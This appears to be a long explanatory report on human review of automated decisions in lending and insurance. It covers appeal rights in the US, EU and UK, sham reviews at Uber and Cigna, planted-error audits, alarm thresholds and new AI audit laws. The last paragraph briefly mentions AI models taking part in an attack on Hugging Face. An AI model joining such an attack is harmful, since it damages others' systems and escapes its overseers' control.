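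| The collections agent refuses a payment holiday to someone in arrears | Human intervention, if the effect is serious enough | The same | Usually nothing, because Regulation B excludes action on an account in arrears |
| Software picks the hour for a reminder | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing |

The US approach is weakest in the third row. A person who can't pay may suffer more from losing a payment holiday than from being refused a loan, but a duty to give reasons for refusing credit doesn't apply when she loses the payment holiday.

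### Reasons for everyone or review on request

A duty to give reasons helps people who would never think of complaining, because it can alert them to mistakes they didn't know about. Suppose 600 of the invented lender's 29,900 refusals rest on a fact that the applicant would recognise as wrong. If the refusal letters gave no reasons and 3% of refused applicants asked for a review, the lender would carry out about 900 reviews, but only about 18 would concern those 600 people. If every letter gave specific reasons and a third of the 600 wrote back, the lender would hear from 200 of them. These percentages are guesses, and people who have suffered an error may be readier to complain than others.

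Having to give reasons also makes a company more careful before anyone complains. A lender that must state a reason, such as "too many debts", in thousands of letters has to make sure its model can produce an accurate one. If the same odd reason keeps turning up, somebody may investigate.

Giving a reason for refusing a loan doesn't oblige the lender to change its decision. A lender may tell an applicant that her income was too low because her form omits a second income. The reason is true of the income on the form, but she needs someone who will look at her pay slips and has the power to approve the loan. A careless lender may also give a stock phrase that tells the applicant almost nothing.

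Reviewing a decision works better than explaining it to the customer when the company has good reason for secrecy, as it does with fraud scores. An analyst can release an honest customer's money without telling her which signals led to the freeze.

A customer can't see how closely a manager reviewed her file, so she can't tell whether a right limited to automated decisions applies to her. The company also has an incentive to claim that the review was thorough. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of this dispute by granting the right whenever automated processing is used. US law avoids it because the rights it grants don't depend on whether the decision was automated.

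The two rights work best together, and a company can combine them even where the law requires only one. The invented lender could print the main reasons in all 29,900 letters and offer a review to anyone who replies with a new fact or a correction. If 1,000 people did so each year and each review took twenty minutes, the total would be about 330 hours, or about a tenth of the time its managers already spend reading applications.

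### One declined applicant

Take the applicant who scored 631 because the model counted a loan she had repaid as still open. Nobody read her file.

In the US, her letter gives too much outstanding debt as a main reason. She knows she repaid the loan, so she orders her credit report and finds the loan listed as open. The bureau corrects the entry three weeks later. If nothing else has changed, she scores 655 when she applies again. If the error had been in the lender's own records, her credit report would not have shown it. She would have had to persuade the lender's staff to look for the mistake, with no federal right to a review.

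In the EU, the lender tells her in the letter that it used automated processing and that she may ask for human assessment. She asks for an explanation, sees that it lists the $4,000 loan and sends proof of repayment. The lender has to correct the data and, at her request, review both the score and the refusal. She doesn't need to apply again. This can fail at the start, because the lender doesn't have to give the reasons unless she asks. If she assumes that a computer's decision is final and throws the letter away, the error stays in her file.

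If a manager had read the application, missed the error and confirmed the refusal, the applicant's position in the US would be the same. In the EU, she would lose her rights under Article 22 but keep her right to a review under consumer credit law. In the UK, she could still have the erroneous loan removed from her data, but the lender would have no duty under the 2025 Act to reconsider its decision.

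## Running a human review that can change the result

The EU applicant who scored 631 can ask the invented lender for a review, but the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't set a deadline or specify who should carry it out. The lender could send her request to the manager who refused her. Whether a review is worth requesting depends mostly on how the company runs it.

### Getting the case to a reviewer

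The applicant learns from the refusal letter why the lender turned her down. She also has to learn from it what she can do next, so the lender might add:

*If any of this is wrong, or we have missed something, reply to this letter, e-mail us or call us within 60 days. You don't need a form or a legal reason. Someone who had no part in the first decision will look at your application again and can approve it. We will answer within ten working days.*

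The lender should treat an objection as valid however it arrives. If the applicant tells a call-centre adviser "I paid that loan off", the adviser should log an objection on the spot instead of asking her to write in. Sixty days is a fairly short time to allow for objections. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to object, free of charge, when a platform removes their posts. But a loan applicant's finances can change a lot in six months, so after 60 days the lender could correct the data and take a new application.

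Some decisions harm the customer while she waits for the review. If the lender has frozen her account or refused her a payment holiday, it should suspend the effect of that decision during the review wherever it safely can. A refused loan has no effect to suspend, so a quick review matters more in that case.

Before the reviewer opens the file, staff should send the applicant the facts the lender used and ask what is wrong or missing. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 call for a reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Staff should also look for errors and missing facts themselves. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, describes health insurers that refused requests, citing a lack of documents, when the patients'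 existing medical records were sufficient. At the invented lender, the old loan may be one the lender made itself, in which case another department already has proof of repayment.

The reviewer should not be the person who made the first decision, because a manager who confirmed a refusal has to admit a mistake to reverse it. Managers took part in 7,400 of the lender's 29,900 refusals, and those cases need a second manager who doesn't report to the first. Nobody read the other 22,500 applications, so any trained manager can review them.

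### Judging the case before seeing the score

Automation bias can affect a second review as easily as the first. The lender can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer the application, the evidence and the applicant's own account, while hiding the score and any earlier manager's notes. She writes "approve" or "decline" and a two-line reason. She then sees the score and may change her decision if she explains why. She needs to see the score because it may well predict repayment better than her own impression.

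The lender should keep each reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the score. If reviewers who first wrote "approve" nearly always switch once they see the score, the score is still determining the outcome.

Reviewers will also guess that every file in the queue is a refusal and may assume there was a good reason for it, so the lender can mix in some applications it approved. Reviewing 90 of these a year, at 45 minutes each, would take up to 68 hours. None of this works well for suspected fraud, where the score and the signals behind it may be the only evidence.

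### Changing the result and repairing the damage

The reviewer has to be able to correct the data, run the score again and approve the loan. If the loan is above her limit, the case goes to someone who can approve it, within the same ten days. If the lender's rules forbid approval, as they do for scores below 600, the lender should explain in the refusal letter that only a correction to the data can help, so that applicants don't spend time collecting pay slips the reviewer isn't allowed to use.

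Her reply should deal with the point the applicant raised. "We have carefully reviewed your application and our decision remains unchanged" would fit any objection, so it gives no sign that anyone read this one. A useful reply is hardly longer:

*You told us that you had repaid the $4,000 loan, and your statement confirms it. We have removed it from your debts. Your score is now 655, and we have approved your loan on the terms we offered when you applied.*

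If the refusal stands, the reply should say which of her facts the reviewer accepted, why they weren't enough and where she can complain next.

Approving the loan may not put everything right. Staff also have to correct the record at its source, so the next data update doesn't restore the error, and tell anyone who received the wrong data from the lender. If the applicant borrowed $10,000 elsewhere at six percentage points more while she waited, the mistake is costing her about $50 a month, and the lender should consider reimbursing her.

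Staff should then look for other people affected by the same fault. Suppose they discover that in March a credit bureau's data feed stopped marking repaid loans as closed. They search for everyone the lender has refused since then whose loan is listed as open in that feed, and find 400 people. If the loan hadn't been counted, 140 of them would have passed the cut-off. Staff can't assume that all 140 have repaid, but they can write and ask. If only 3% of the 400 had objected, the lender would have heard from 12 people.

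### Reviews that change nothing

Uber told a Dutch court that human teams had reviewed its decisions to dismiss certain drivers, according to the trade magazine Personnel Today. The drivers had received a notice that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they lost much of their income. They had no personal contact with Uber about this, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. A lower court accepted Uber's argument, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Jacob Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers. The appeal court treated the decisions as solely automated, which strengthened the drivers' right to an explanation.

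The finding about symbolic reviews concerned Uber, but the three linked judgments also covered Ola, another ride-hailing company. The court ordered both companies to disclose the personal data and profiling behind drivers' "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles", according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. (The judgments were about data, despite that title.) The court rejected the companies' argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

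According to the drivers' union ADCU, Uber also had to explain which factors it used and how it weighted them, so that drivers could reasonably challenge their dismissal. A driver who knows only that Uber suspects fraud can do little except deny it. If he learns that the system flagged a detour on a particular night, he can explain that a bridge was closed. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers, and the union says the company had to pay €584,000 in penalties.

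In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case and described these findings in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026).

Uber says it will appeal the fine. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud,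 and even a brief suspension can leave a driver unable to pay that week's rent.

Review by a qualified person with full authority can also be a formality if she has no time to do it properly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, with The Capitol Forum, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused to pay 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx. According to internal spreadsheets, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. That is 100 hours of work in total, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each.

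Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes (ProPublica). In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said the process covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. A doctor doesn't need 45 minutes to check a code on a cheap test, so a short average review time doesn't by itself prove that the refusals were wrong. But a refusal labelled "not medically necessary" suggests that someone read the patient's file, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

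Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 also listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the job well in that time. The Cigna doctors were making first decisions, but a company can put the same time pressure on people who hear objections.

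Regulators increasingly look at what the human reviewer actually does. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough under the GDPR. In the UK, commentary published by Chambers, a legal directory, says a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. So a careful review in April doesn't turn an automatic refusal in March into a human decision, and the company still needs a lawful way to automate the refusal.

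The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from March, explains how the UK regulator interprets the new rules. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator planned to publish the final guidance in the summer, and a statutory code that courts must take into account isn't expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

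### What appeals figures show

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. They cover requests for advance approval of treatment, whether or not insurers used AI to decide them. In 2024 insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 380,000, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

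*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), also from the health policy organisation KFF, reports a rate of 67% for 2025. The newer figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it probably doesn't reflect a sudden fall. In two other parts of the US insurance market, the rates were 47% and 43%.

People who appeal tend to have stronger cases than those who don't, or a doctor willing to write letters, or a relative who knows the system, so a high rate of successful appeals doesn't show that most refusals were wrong. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor finally sends a missing document, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse the original request. A member of Congress made a similar inference about Cigna in 2023, when she noted that about 80% of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals were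 overturned and suggested that, if Cigna's rates were similar, its customers were paying for care their insurance should cover (ProPublica).

For a report on Medicare Advantage, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, by contrast, patients and doctors won more than 80% of the appeals they filed, which covered 7.5% of refusals, according to KFF.

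Of every 100 refusals, 13 were wrong and about 7.5 led to an appeal. The 92.5 uncontested refusals therefore included 5.5 wrong ones if every appeal concerned a wrong refusal, and all 13 if none did. That puts their error rate between about 6% and 14%, far below the 80% success rate on appeal, but even 6% of several million refusals would affect many patients. The comparison is rough because the sample came from 15 large insurers and the inspector general applied a different test from the one insurers use on appeal.

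A very high overturn rate in one category still deserves attention, because something is probably wrong with the first decision or with the way the insurer asks for documents. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that 19 insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals of nursing-facility care from June 2024. The figure was 97% for refusals by naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. Patients and doctors had appealed only 18% of all the nursing-facility refusals, and the inspector general was concerned about the rest. According to the hospital association ASHE, insurers reversed 36% and 43% of appealed refusals for two other kinds of care after a hospital stay.

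The invented lender could have the same overturn rate in two very different situations. Suppose its reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Few wrong refusals | Many wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among all 29,900 | 1,500 (5%) | 6,000 (20%) |
| Wrongly refused people who ask for a review | 360 | 360 |
| Rightly refused people who ask for a review | 537 | 537 |
| Overturn rate | 40% | 40% |
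| Wrong refusals that nobody contests | 1,140 | 5,640 |

The lender has to review some uncontested refusals to find out which column it is in. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take 150 hours. If reviewers found eight mistakes, the true rate among uncontested refusals would probably be between 2% and 8%, which would rule out the second column. Reviewers would miss any mistake that only the applicant could point out, such as an unlisted second income, unless they also contacted the applicants.

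### How many reviewers

A manager needs twenty minutes to read an application. A review takes longer because the reviewer must also check new evidence, perhaps call the applicant, and write a reply. The table below shows how many staff the invented lender needs if each review takes 45 minutes and each reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for casework after holidays, training and meetings. The last column shows the time available per case if the lender sets aside 673 hours, enough for the first row, and never adds more.

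| Share of refused applicants who contest | Reviews a year | Hours needed | Reviewers needed | Minutes per case with 673 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 897 | 673 | 0.6 | 45 |
| 5% | 1,495 | 1,121 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 10% | 2,990 | 2,243 | 1.9 | 13.5 |
| 15% | 4,485 | 3,364 | 2.8 | 9 |

A reviewer can't read a file properly in nine minutes. She will probably confirm most refusals, since she can confirm one with a standard letter but needs evidence to reverse it. If she spends 45 minutes on each case, she finishes 897 in a year and leaves 3,588 people waiting, whose cases would take her another four years.

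The lender can't be sure which row it will be in. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, according to KFF. A clearer letter and an easier way to object will raise the share, so a lender that introduces them without adding reviewers will make the later steps worse. It should plan for 3% but agree in advance where extra trained people, such as managers in other teams, will come from once the average wait passes a week.

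The loans that result from reviews can cover some of this cost. Each review costs the lender about $34 in a manager's time, at $45 an hour. If 10% of borrowers who score 655 default, a loan to one of them earns an expected $140, so the reviews break even if about one in four leads to such a loan. The lender shouldn't make that rate a target, because it owes some applicants a review whether or not it expects to profit.

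### Who has to find the mistake

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two US law professors, argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that people should get a hearing before they lose something important, and want it to supplement rules for whole AI systems. They classify contest procedures by whether the law sets precise steps or a general standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also specifies when the person must win.

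The applicant with the repaid loan would be best off with both US law and the EU directive. US law is more precise and requires the credit bureau to delete information it can't verify, but only the directive gets her application reopened.

In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined ideas from published research into a framework for designing AI systems that people can contest. It includes explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system, along with practices for developers to follow before and after launch. They didn't test the framework on a working system, so it is more useful as a list of things to build than as evidence that they work.

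The main objection to relying on appeals is that they leave the work to the person harmed. That person has to suspect a mistake, find proof and wait, often while short of money or ill. People who can't do this get nothing, and the company may take their silence as agreement.

The Uber cases suggest that organisations can carry some of the burden. A union and a workers' data rights group brought the Amsterdam cases. The French League of Human Rights, acting on behalf of more than 170 drivers, filed the complaint that led to the fine. But it filed in 2020 and the fine came six years later, far too late for a driver who needed to work that week.

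A company can review some decisions without waiting for an objection. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically checks every refusal that an insurer upholds on appeal. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to look more closely the first time, and may help explain why they reverse more refusals than insurers in the other two markets. The invented lender could send one in twenty of its upheld refusals to an outside credit specialist and automatically review every refusal that would cut off someone in hardship. These checks should supplement appeals, because only the applicant can tell the lender about income it doesn't know about.

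### Using AI in the review

When the lender receives too many objections to keep up with, it will be tempted to use AI to handle them. Customers can also use a chatbot to write a polite objection in seconds. This may help people who struggle to write letters, but it could also raise the lender's objection rate from 3% to 15% quite quickly.

AI is safest in work that a person can easily check, such as sorting objections by urgency, retrieving the old loan statement from an archive, or listing other customers with the same data error. If it also summarised the files and cut a review from 45 minutes to 30, the lender could handle 4,485 objections a year with 1.9 reviewers instead of 2.8. But if 2% of the summaries left out the decisive fact, they would mislead reviewers in about 90 of those cases. Reviewers should therefore read the customer's own words and the original evidence, and use the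 summary only to find things in the file.

An AI recommendation to approve or decline is harder to justify. If it comes from the scoring model, or from another model given the same incorrect debt data, the review will tend to repeat the mistake. Hiding the score from the reviewer also achieves little if she sees the recommendation before writing down her own view.

The lender could let software reverse a refusal on its own when a correction from a reliable source, such as the credit bureau, lifts the score above the cut-off. The applicant gets her loan within minutes and loses nothing from the lack of human review. Documents she uploads still need review by a person or a separate fraud check, since some will be forged.

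A lender shouldn't let software confirm a refusal, because a customer who asked for a person and got a second automated decision has not had the human intervention she is entitled to under EU law. The Digital Services Act explicitly requires online platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. A platform could still satisfy that wording with one supervisor for ten thousand complaints, so the lender's own rule should name the person who decides each case and give that person enough time to read it.

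## Auditing the four powers together

To learn whether anyone can use the four powers, a board member of the invented lender, or an auditor working for her, has to find out what happened the last time somebody tried to use each one. She could read the stop mandate, the override rules, the staff contract and the refusal letter without learning this.

US bank regulators take a similar view of internal auditors' job. In its April 2026 guidance on models, the Federal Reserve says auditors should generally judge whether a bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies, and leave it to others to check each model.

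The auditor should first ask for a list of every AI system the company runs, since she can't test powers over a system she doesn't know about. Duffus and May say many banks can't produce a current list sorted by risk, though they give no figure. She can then test each power for every system on the list.

| Power | Document to ask for | Test to run | Figure to track | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
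| Stop | The mandate, and the records of past stops and restarts | An unannounced stop drill | Actions the agent takes after the stop order | The officer on duty phones someone for permission |
| Override | The reason and evidence for 50 overrides picked at random | Files with planted errors | Share of planted errors that managers catch | Managers confirm wrong scores as readily as right ones |
| Staff challenge | The log of disputes, with the answers | A call from an auditor posing as a customer, with a wrong recommendation on the adviser's screen | Share of disputes answered on time with a reason | The log is almost empty |
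| Customer challenge | Refusal letters, objections and replies | Complaints from auditors posing as customers | Share of valid complaints that end in a lasting correction | The reply would fit any complaint |

The auditor should pick the cases herself, because a department head will choose disputes that were handled well. She should then follow a few of them to the end. If a reviewer reversed a loan refusal in May, the auditor can check how long the reviewer had the file open, whether the applicant got the money, and whether the correction is still in the lender's records.

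### Planting errors

In the invented lender's records, a manager who read a file and agreed with the score looks the same as one who clicked "confirm" without reading it. An auditor can tell them apart by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the managers catch.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Software projects a picture of a gun or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. US aviation officials hoped the tests would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Real bombs are very rare, and people are worse at spotting things they hardly ever see.

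In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 undercover tests, in which recruited people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the undercover attempts, and those who did well with the false images tended to do well in the undercover tests too. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so a lender's catch rate will probably overstate its managers' performance as well.

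The invented lender could mix 300 made-up applications a year into the 10,000 that its managers read, or about 3%, which is close to the airport's share of bags. In 100 of them the score would be too high, for instance because it ignores a lost job that the employer's letter mentions. In another 100 it would be too low, because the model still counts a loan that has been repaid. The last 100 would contain no error, because otherwise a manager who changed every result would get a perfect mark. Reading all 300 would take 100 hours and cost $4,500.

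If the managers catch 140 of the 200 errors, the team's true rate is probably between 63% and 76%, which is precise enough for a board. Estimates for individual managers are less precise. If ten managers share the tests, each sees 20 errors a year, and one who catches 14 could have a true rate from about 50% to 85%. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a rough comparison of groups, and between 159 and 324 to reach the higher standard they recommend when a result has consequences for the person. The lender therefore shouldn't base pay or discipline on individual managers' scores.

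The files also have to be hard enough and look real. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when screeners approach a 90% catch rate, because the test then no longer separates good screeners from average ones. They also cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Before using its made-up applicants, the lender can ask a manager from another team to pick them out of a pile of real ones, because if she can spot them, others can too.

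### Keeping real customers out of the test

In an airport, the screener has to examine the real bag again once the software has removed the false gun. A lender that planted a wrong score on a real application would need a similar second look, and the manager might still be influenced by the first score. Made-up applicants avoid this problem, but the lender's systems should block any letter, payment or credit bureau enquiry in their names. Engineers should also keep these files out of the monthly figures and the data they use to rebuild the model, and remove them afterwards as carefully as they clean up after a stop drill.

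The system should tell a manager that a file was a test only after she has recorded her decision. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only when the software inserts them may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no false image. A manager who knew before deciding which files were tests could likewise assume that the other files were correct and miss a real error.

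The lender can test its advisers by having auditors ring up as invented borrowers and showing wrong recommendations only for those accounts. It should tell advisers that these calls will happen, but not when. Nobody should plant a wrong recommendation in a real customer's call, because if the adviser missed it, a person in arrears could lose a payment holiday.

### Complaints from invented customers

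According to Buser and colleagues, false images can't replace undercover tests, partly because the images test only one step of a screener's work. Planted files are limited in the same way. They test whether a manager notices an error, but not whether a customer who notices one can get it corrected.

Suppose the invented lender's auditors send 40 complaints a year about refusals of made-up applicants. Twenty include proof of a mistake that should reverse the refusal, and the other 20 should fail. Some auditors write a tidy letter with documents attached, while others phone and say only that they paid the loan off. These are the results for the 20 valid complaints:

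| Stage | Complaints left |
|---|---|
| Auditors complain | 20 |
| Staff log an objection | 19 |
| A reviewer replies within ten working days | 17 |
| The reviewer approves the loan | 14 |
| The approval survives the next data update | 12 |

The review team would report that it upheld 14 of the 17 valid complaints it answered on time, or 82%. But only 12 of the 20 customers, or 60%, would have received a lasting correction. The lender also learns at which step the other eight cases failed, so the call centre can deal with a missing log entry and the engineers can deal with the two approvals that disappeared overnight.

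At 45 minutes each, the 40 reviews take 30 hours. The lender has to add those hours to the review team's budget, or the test will make real applicants wait longer.

### Reading the signs together

Suppose that in the first month after the credit bureau feed stopped marking repaid loans as closed, the invented lender's managers correct the error in four files, advisers hear about it on five calls, and reviewers reverse six refusals because of it. None of these numbers would worry the team that sees it. But 15 people have told the lender about the same fault, which is plenty of reason for the compliance officer to look into it.

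She will see the 15 only if someone compares the logs and staff record the disputed fact in the same way. A manager's "data error", an adviser's "customer disagrees" and a reviewer's "new evidence" could all refer to the repaid loan. A shared list of facts, such as "debt already repaid" or "income missing", solves most of this inconsistency.

Comments from hospital staff can reveal faults in automatic warnings. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied the reasons that doctors and nurses at a Boston hospital group typed when they dismissed such warnings. The warnings followed fixed rules rather than AI, and the comments didn't normally reach the people who maintained the rules. The researchers checked samples of comments on 120 rules against patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 left out something important. These 75 rules were 27% of all the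 rules in use. One warning about low potassium also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Correcting this cut the number of these warnings from 977 to 474 a week.

Counting the comments didn't help find faulty rules. The 20 rules that drew comments most often included eight faulty ones, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random pick. Sorting the rules by words and punctuation in the comments that suggested annoyance put 16 faulty ones in the top 20. The hospital group now sends every comment to the maintenance team each day with the angry ones highlighted. The invented lender could do the same with its 48 daily disputes.

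A system can also start giving bad advice without anyone changing it. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 warnings at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. One warning told staff when a patient's isolation measures didn't match the infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began overriding it much more often. The dashboard showed the jump but not the reason for it, and technicians found no error in the warning's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with staff suggested that one of several causes was the clinic's decision, around that time, to stop requiring everyone to wear masks.

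### A trigger for the overturn rate

The compliance officer also needs to know when a rise in overturned reviews is too large to be luck. The invented lender carries out about 75 reviews a month. Suppose its reviewers usually overturn 10% of refusals, rather than the 40% in the earlier example, so that she expects seven or eight a month. If each review independently has a 10% chance of success, the probability of 16 or more is

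P(X ≥ 16) = Σ C(75, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(75 − *k*), summed from *k* = 16 to 75

which is about 0.3%. A false alarm would occur about once in 30 years.

When the count reaches 16, she should read those files within a day, which takes about five hours. If several of them contain the same wrong fact, she can stop automatic refusals for every applicant with that fact in their file and have managers read those applications instead. If she can't tell how far the fault goes, she should stop the model. Reaching 16 shouldn't stop the model automatically, because a newspaper article about repaid loans could bring many strong complaints in one month without any new fault.

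A very low count is also worth checking. At the same 10% rate, chance alone would produce one overturned refusal or none in only about 0.3% of months. More likely, the reviewers are short of time or have been told to uphold refusals.

False alarms become a bigger problem when a company watches many products. Suppose a large bank applies the trigger to 40 products, each with 75 reviews a month.

| Overturned reviews that raise the alarm | False alarms a year across 40 products | Chance of catching a doubled overturn rate in a given month |
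|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33 | 84% |
| 16 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 18 | 0.2 | 23% |

At 12, compliance staff would investigate a false alarm nearly every other week and would soon stop taking alarms seriously. At 18, they would almost never get a false alarm, but a fault that doubled the rate would go unnoticed for about four months on average. Sixteen is a reasonable compromise if staff respond to an alarm with five hours of reading, but a poor one if they have to switch off a product.

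The invented lender has one product, but it could split its 75 reviews by data source. Suppose there are five sources with 15 reviews each, and a fault in one source raises its overturn rate from 10% to 50%. The total number of overturned reviews would reach 16 in only about a quarter of months, because the other 60 reviews would still have a 10% overturn rate. An alarm set at six overturned reviews from any one source would catch the fault in 85% of months. With no fault, an alarm would go off by chance in one of the five sources about once every seven years.

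### Who pays for an objection

An auditor should read the bonus terms along with the policies. Suppose the invented lender promises its head of lending a bonus if the model alone decides 95% of applications. Managers now read 10,000 of the 100,000, so he has to halve that number. He can do this by narrowing the band of scores that goes to managers, which would eliminate roughly half of the 1,500 low-side overrides without any change to the override rules. The lender could instead base his bonus on defaults and on the wrong refusals that auditors find in random samples.

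The way a stop is charged can discourage it just as effectively. Suppose a stop costs $200 an hour and the finance department charges that to the compliance officer's budget. Her department then pays for every stop and saves nothing, however likely the fault is, so judging by her budget alone, she should never stop the collections agent. Charging the head of collections would give him a reason to maintain the agent well, but also a reason to pressure her not to stop it. Charging a central account avoids both problems.

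The auditor should also find out who sets the compliance officer's pay, writes her appraisal and could dismiss her. If the head of collections makes these decisions, the compliance officer is policing the person who decides her bonus. The Federal Reserve lists misaligned incentives between reporting lines as a possible conflict of interest, but it also says that the quality of a model's validation depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart. An independent department can indeed do careless work, but it is hard to be rigorous about your own boss, so the chief executive or the board should decide the compliance officer's pay, appraisal and dismissal.

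Because written terms won't show everything, the auditor can also ask what happened to the last few people who ordered a stop or disputed a recommendation, and read their appraisals from before and after they did so. If nobody has done either, she should talk to staff without their managers present.

### Fines for rights that people couldn't use

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had automatically refused credit card applications from several people with good credit. When the applicants asked why, the company didn't give them the information the law requires, according to the authority's press release, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025).

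HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, explains that the replies were too general for the applicants to follow the decisions. The authority believes people need to know which factors decided their case before they can ask for human review, put their side or contest the result. On that reasoning, a company that doesn't disclose those factors can leave these rights unusable even if it has reviewers ready.

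The authority considerably reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it. The company and the authority also worked out wording that explains a refusal while protecting the company's legitimate secrets, so secrecy is a weak reason for sending customers a vague refusal letter.

Berlin's data protection authority had fined a bank €300,000 over a similar credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* dates that fine to 31 May 2023. Both German fines are much smaller than the one Uber is appealing, and both were for failing to explain decisions rather than for sham reviews.

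A regulator can also restrict the system itself. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled against KSV1870, a credit agency whose automated scores had led an energy supplier to turn away a customer. The authority immediately restricted the agency's processing and ordered both companies to disclose more. Such an order could cost a lender that relies on one model more than a fine would.

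An auditor can check for the Hamburg fault in an hour by taking ten of the company's replies to applicants, removing the names, and asking someone outside the company what they would dispute in each. If that person can't say, the applicants probably couldn't either.

### What the new audit laws examine

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of AI developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work.

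The law comes closest to addressing stop authority in its provisions on senior staff. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before its final passage, requires the auditor to assess in detail how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance. It doesn't require a drill or a planted error. It refers the auditor to generally accepted standards and best practices, so a timid auditor could perhaps satisfy it with interviews and an organisation chart.

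The invented lender is far outside this law, which covers developers with very large models and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The audit concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not whether a borrower can get a refusal reviewed. But the lender could copy the rules on staff reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says large developers must let employees report anonymously, update them every month on what is happening, and send directors a summary every quarter. A monthly update would keep many disputes from being forgotten.

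California has focused on who may check AI systems. The technology news site CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one on how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first group, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

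The same article shows why independence is hard to arrange. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, and few outsiders could have paid for the work themselves. The Illinois bill forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other or agreeing to pay that depends on the result, but it isn't clear that either rule would cover free credits.
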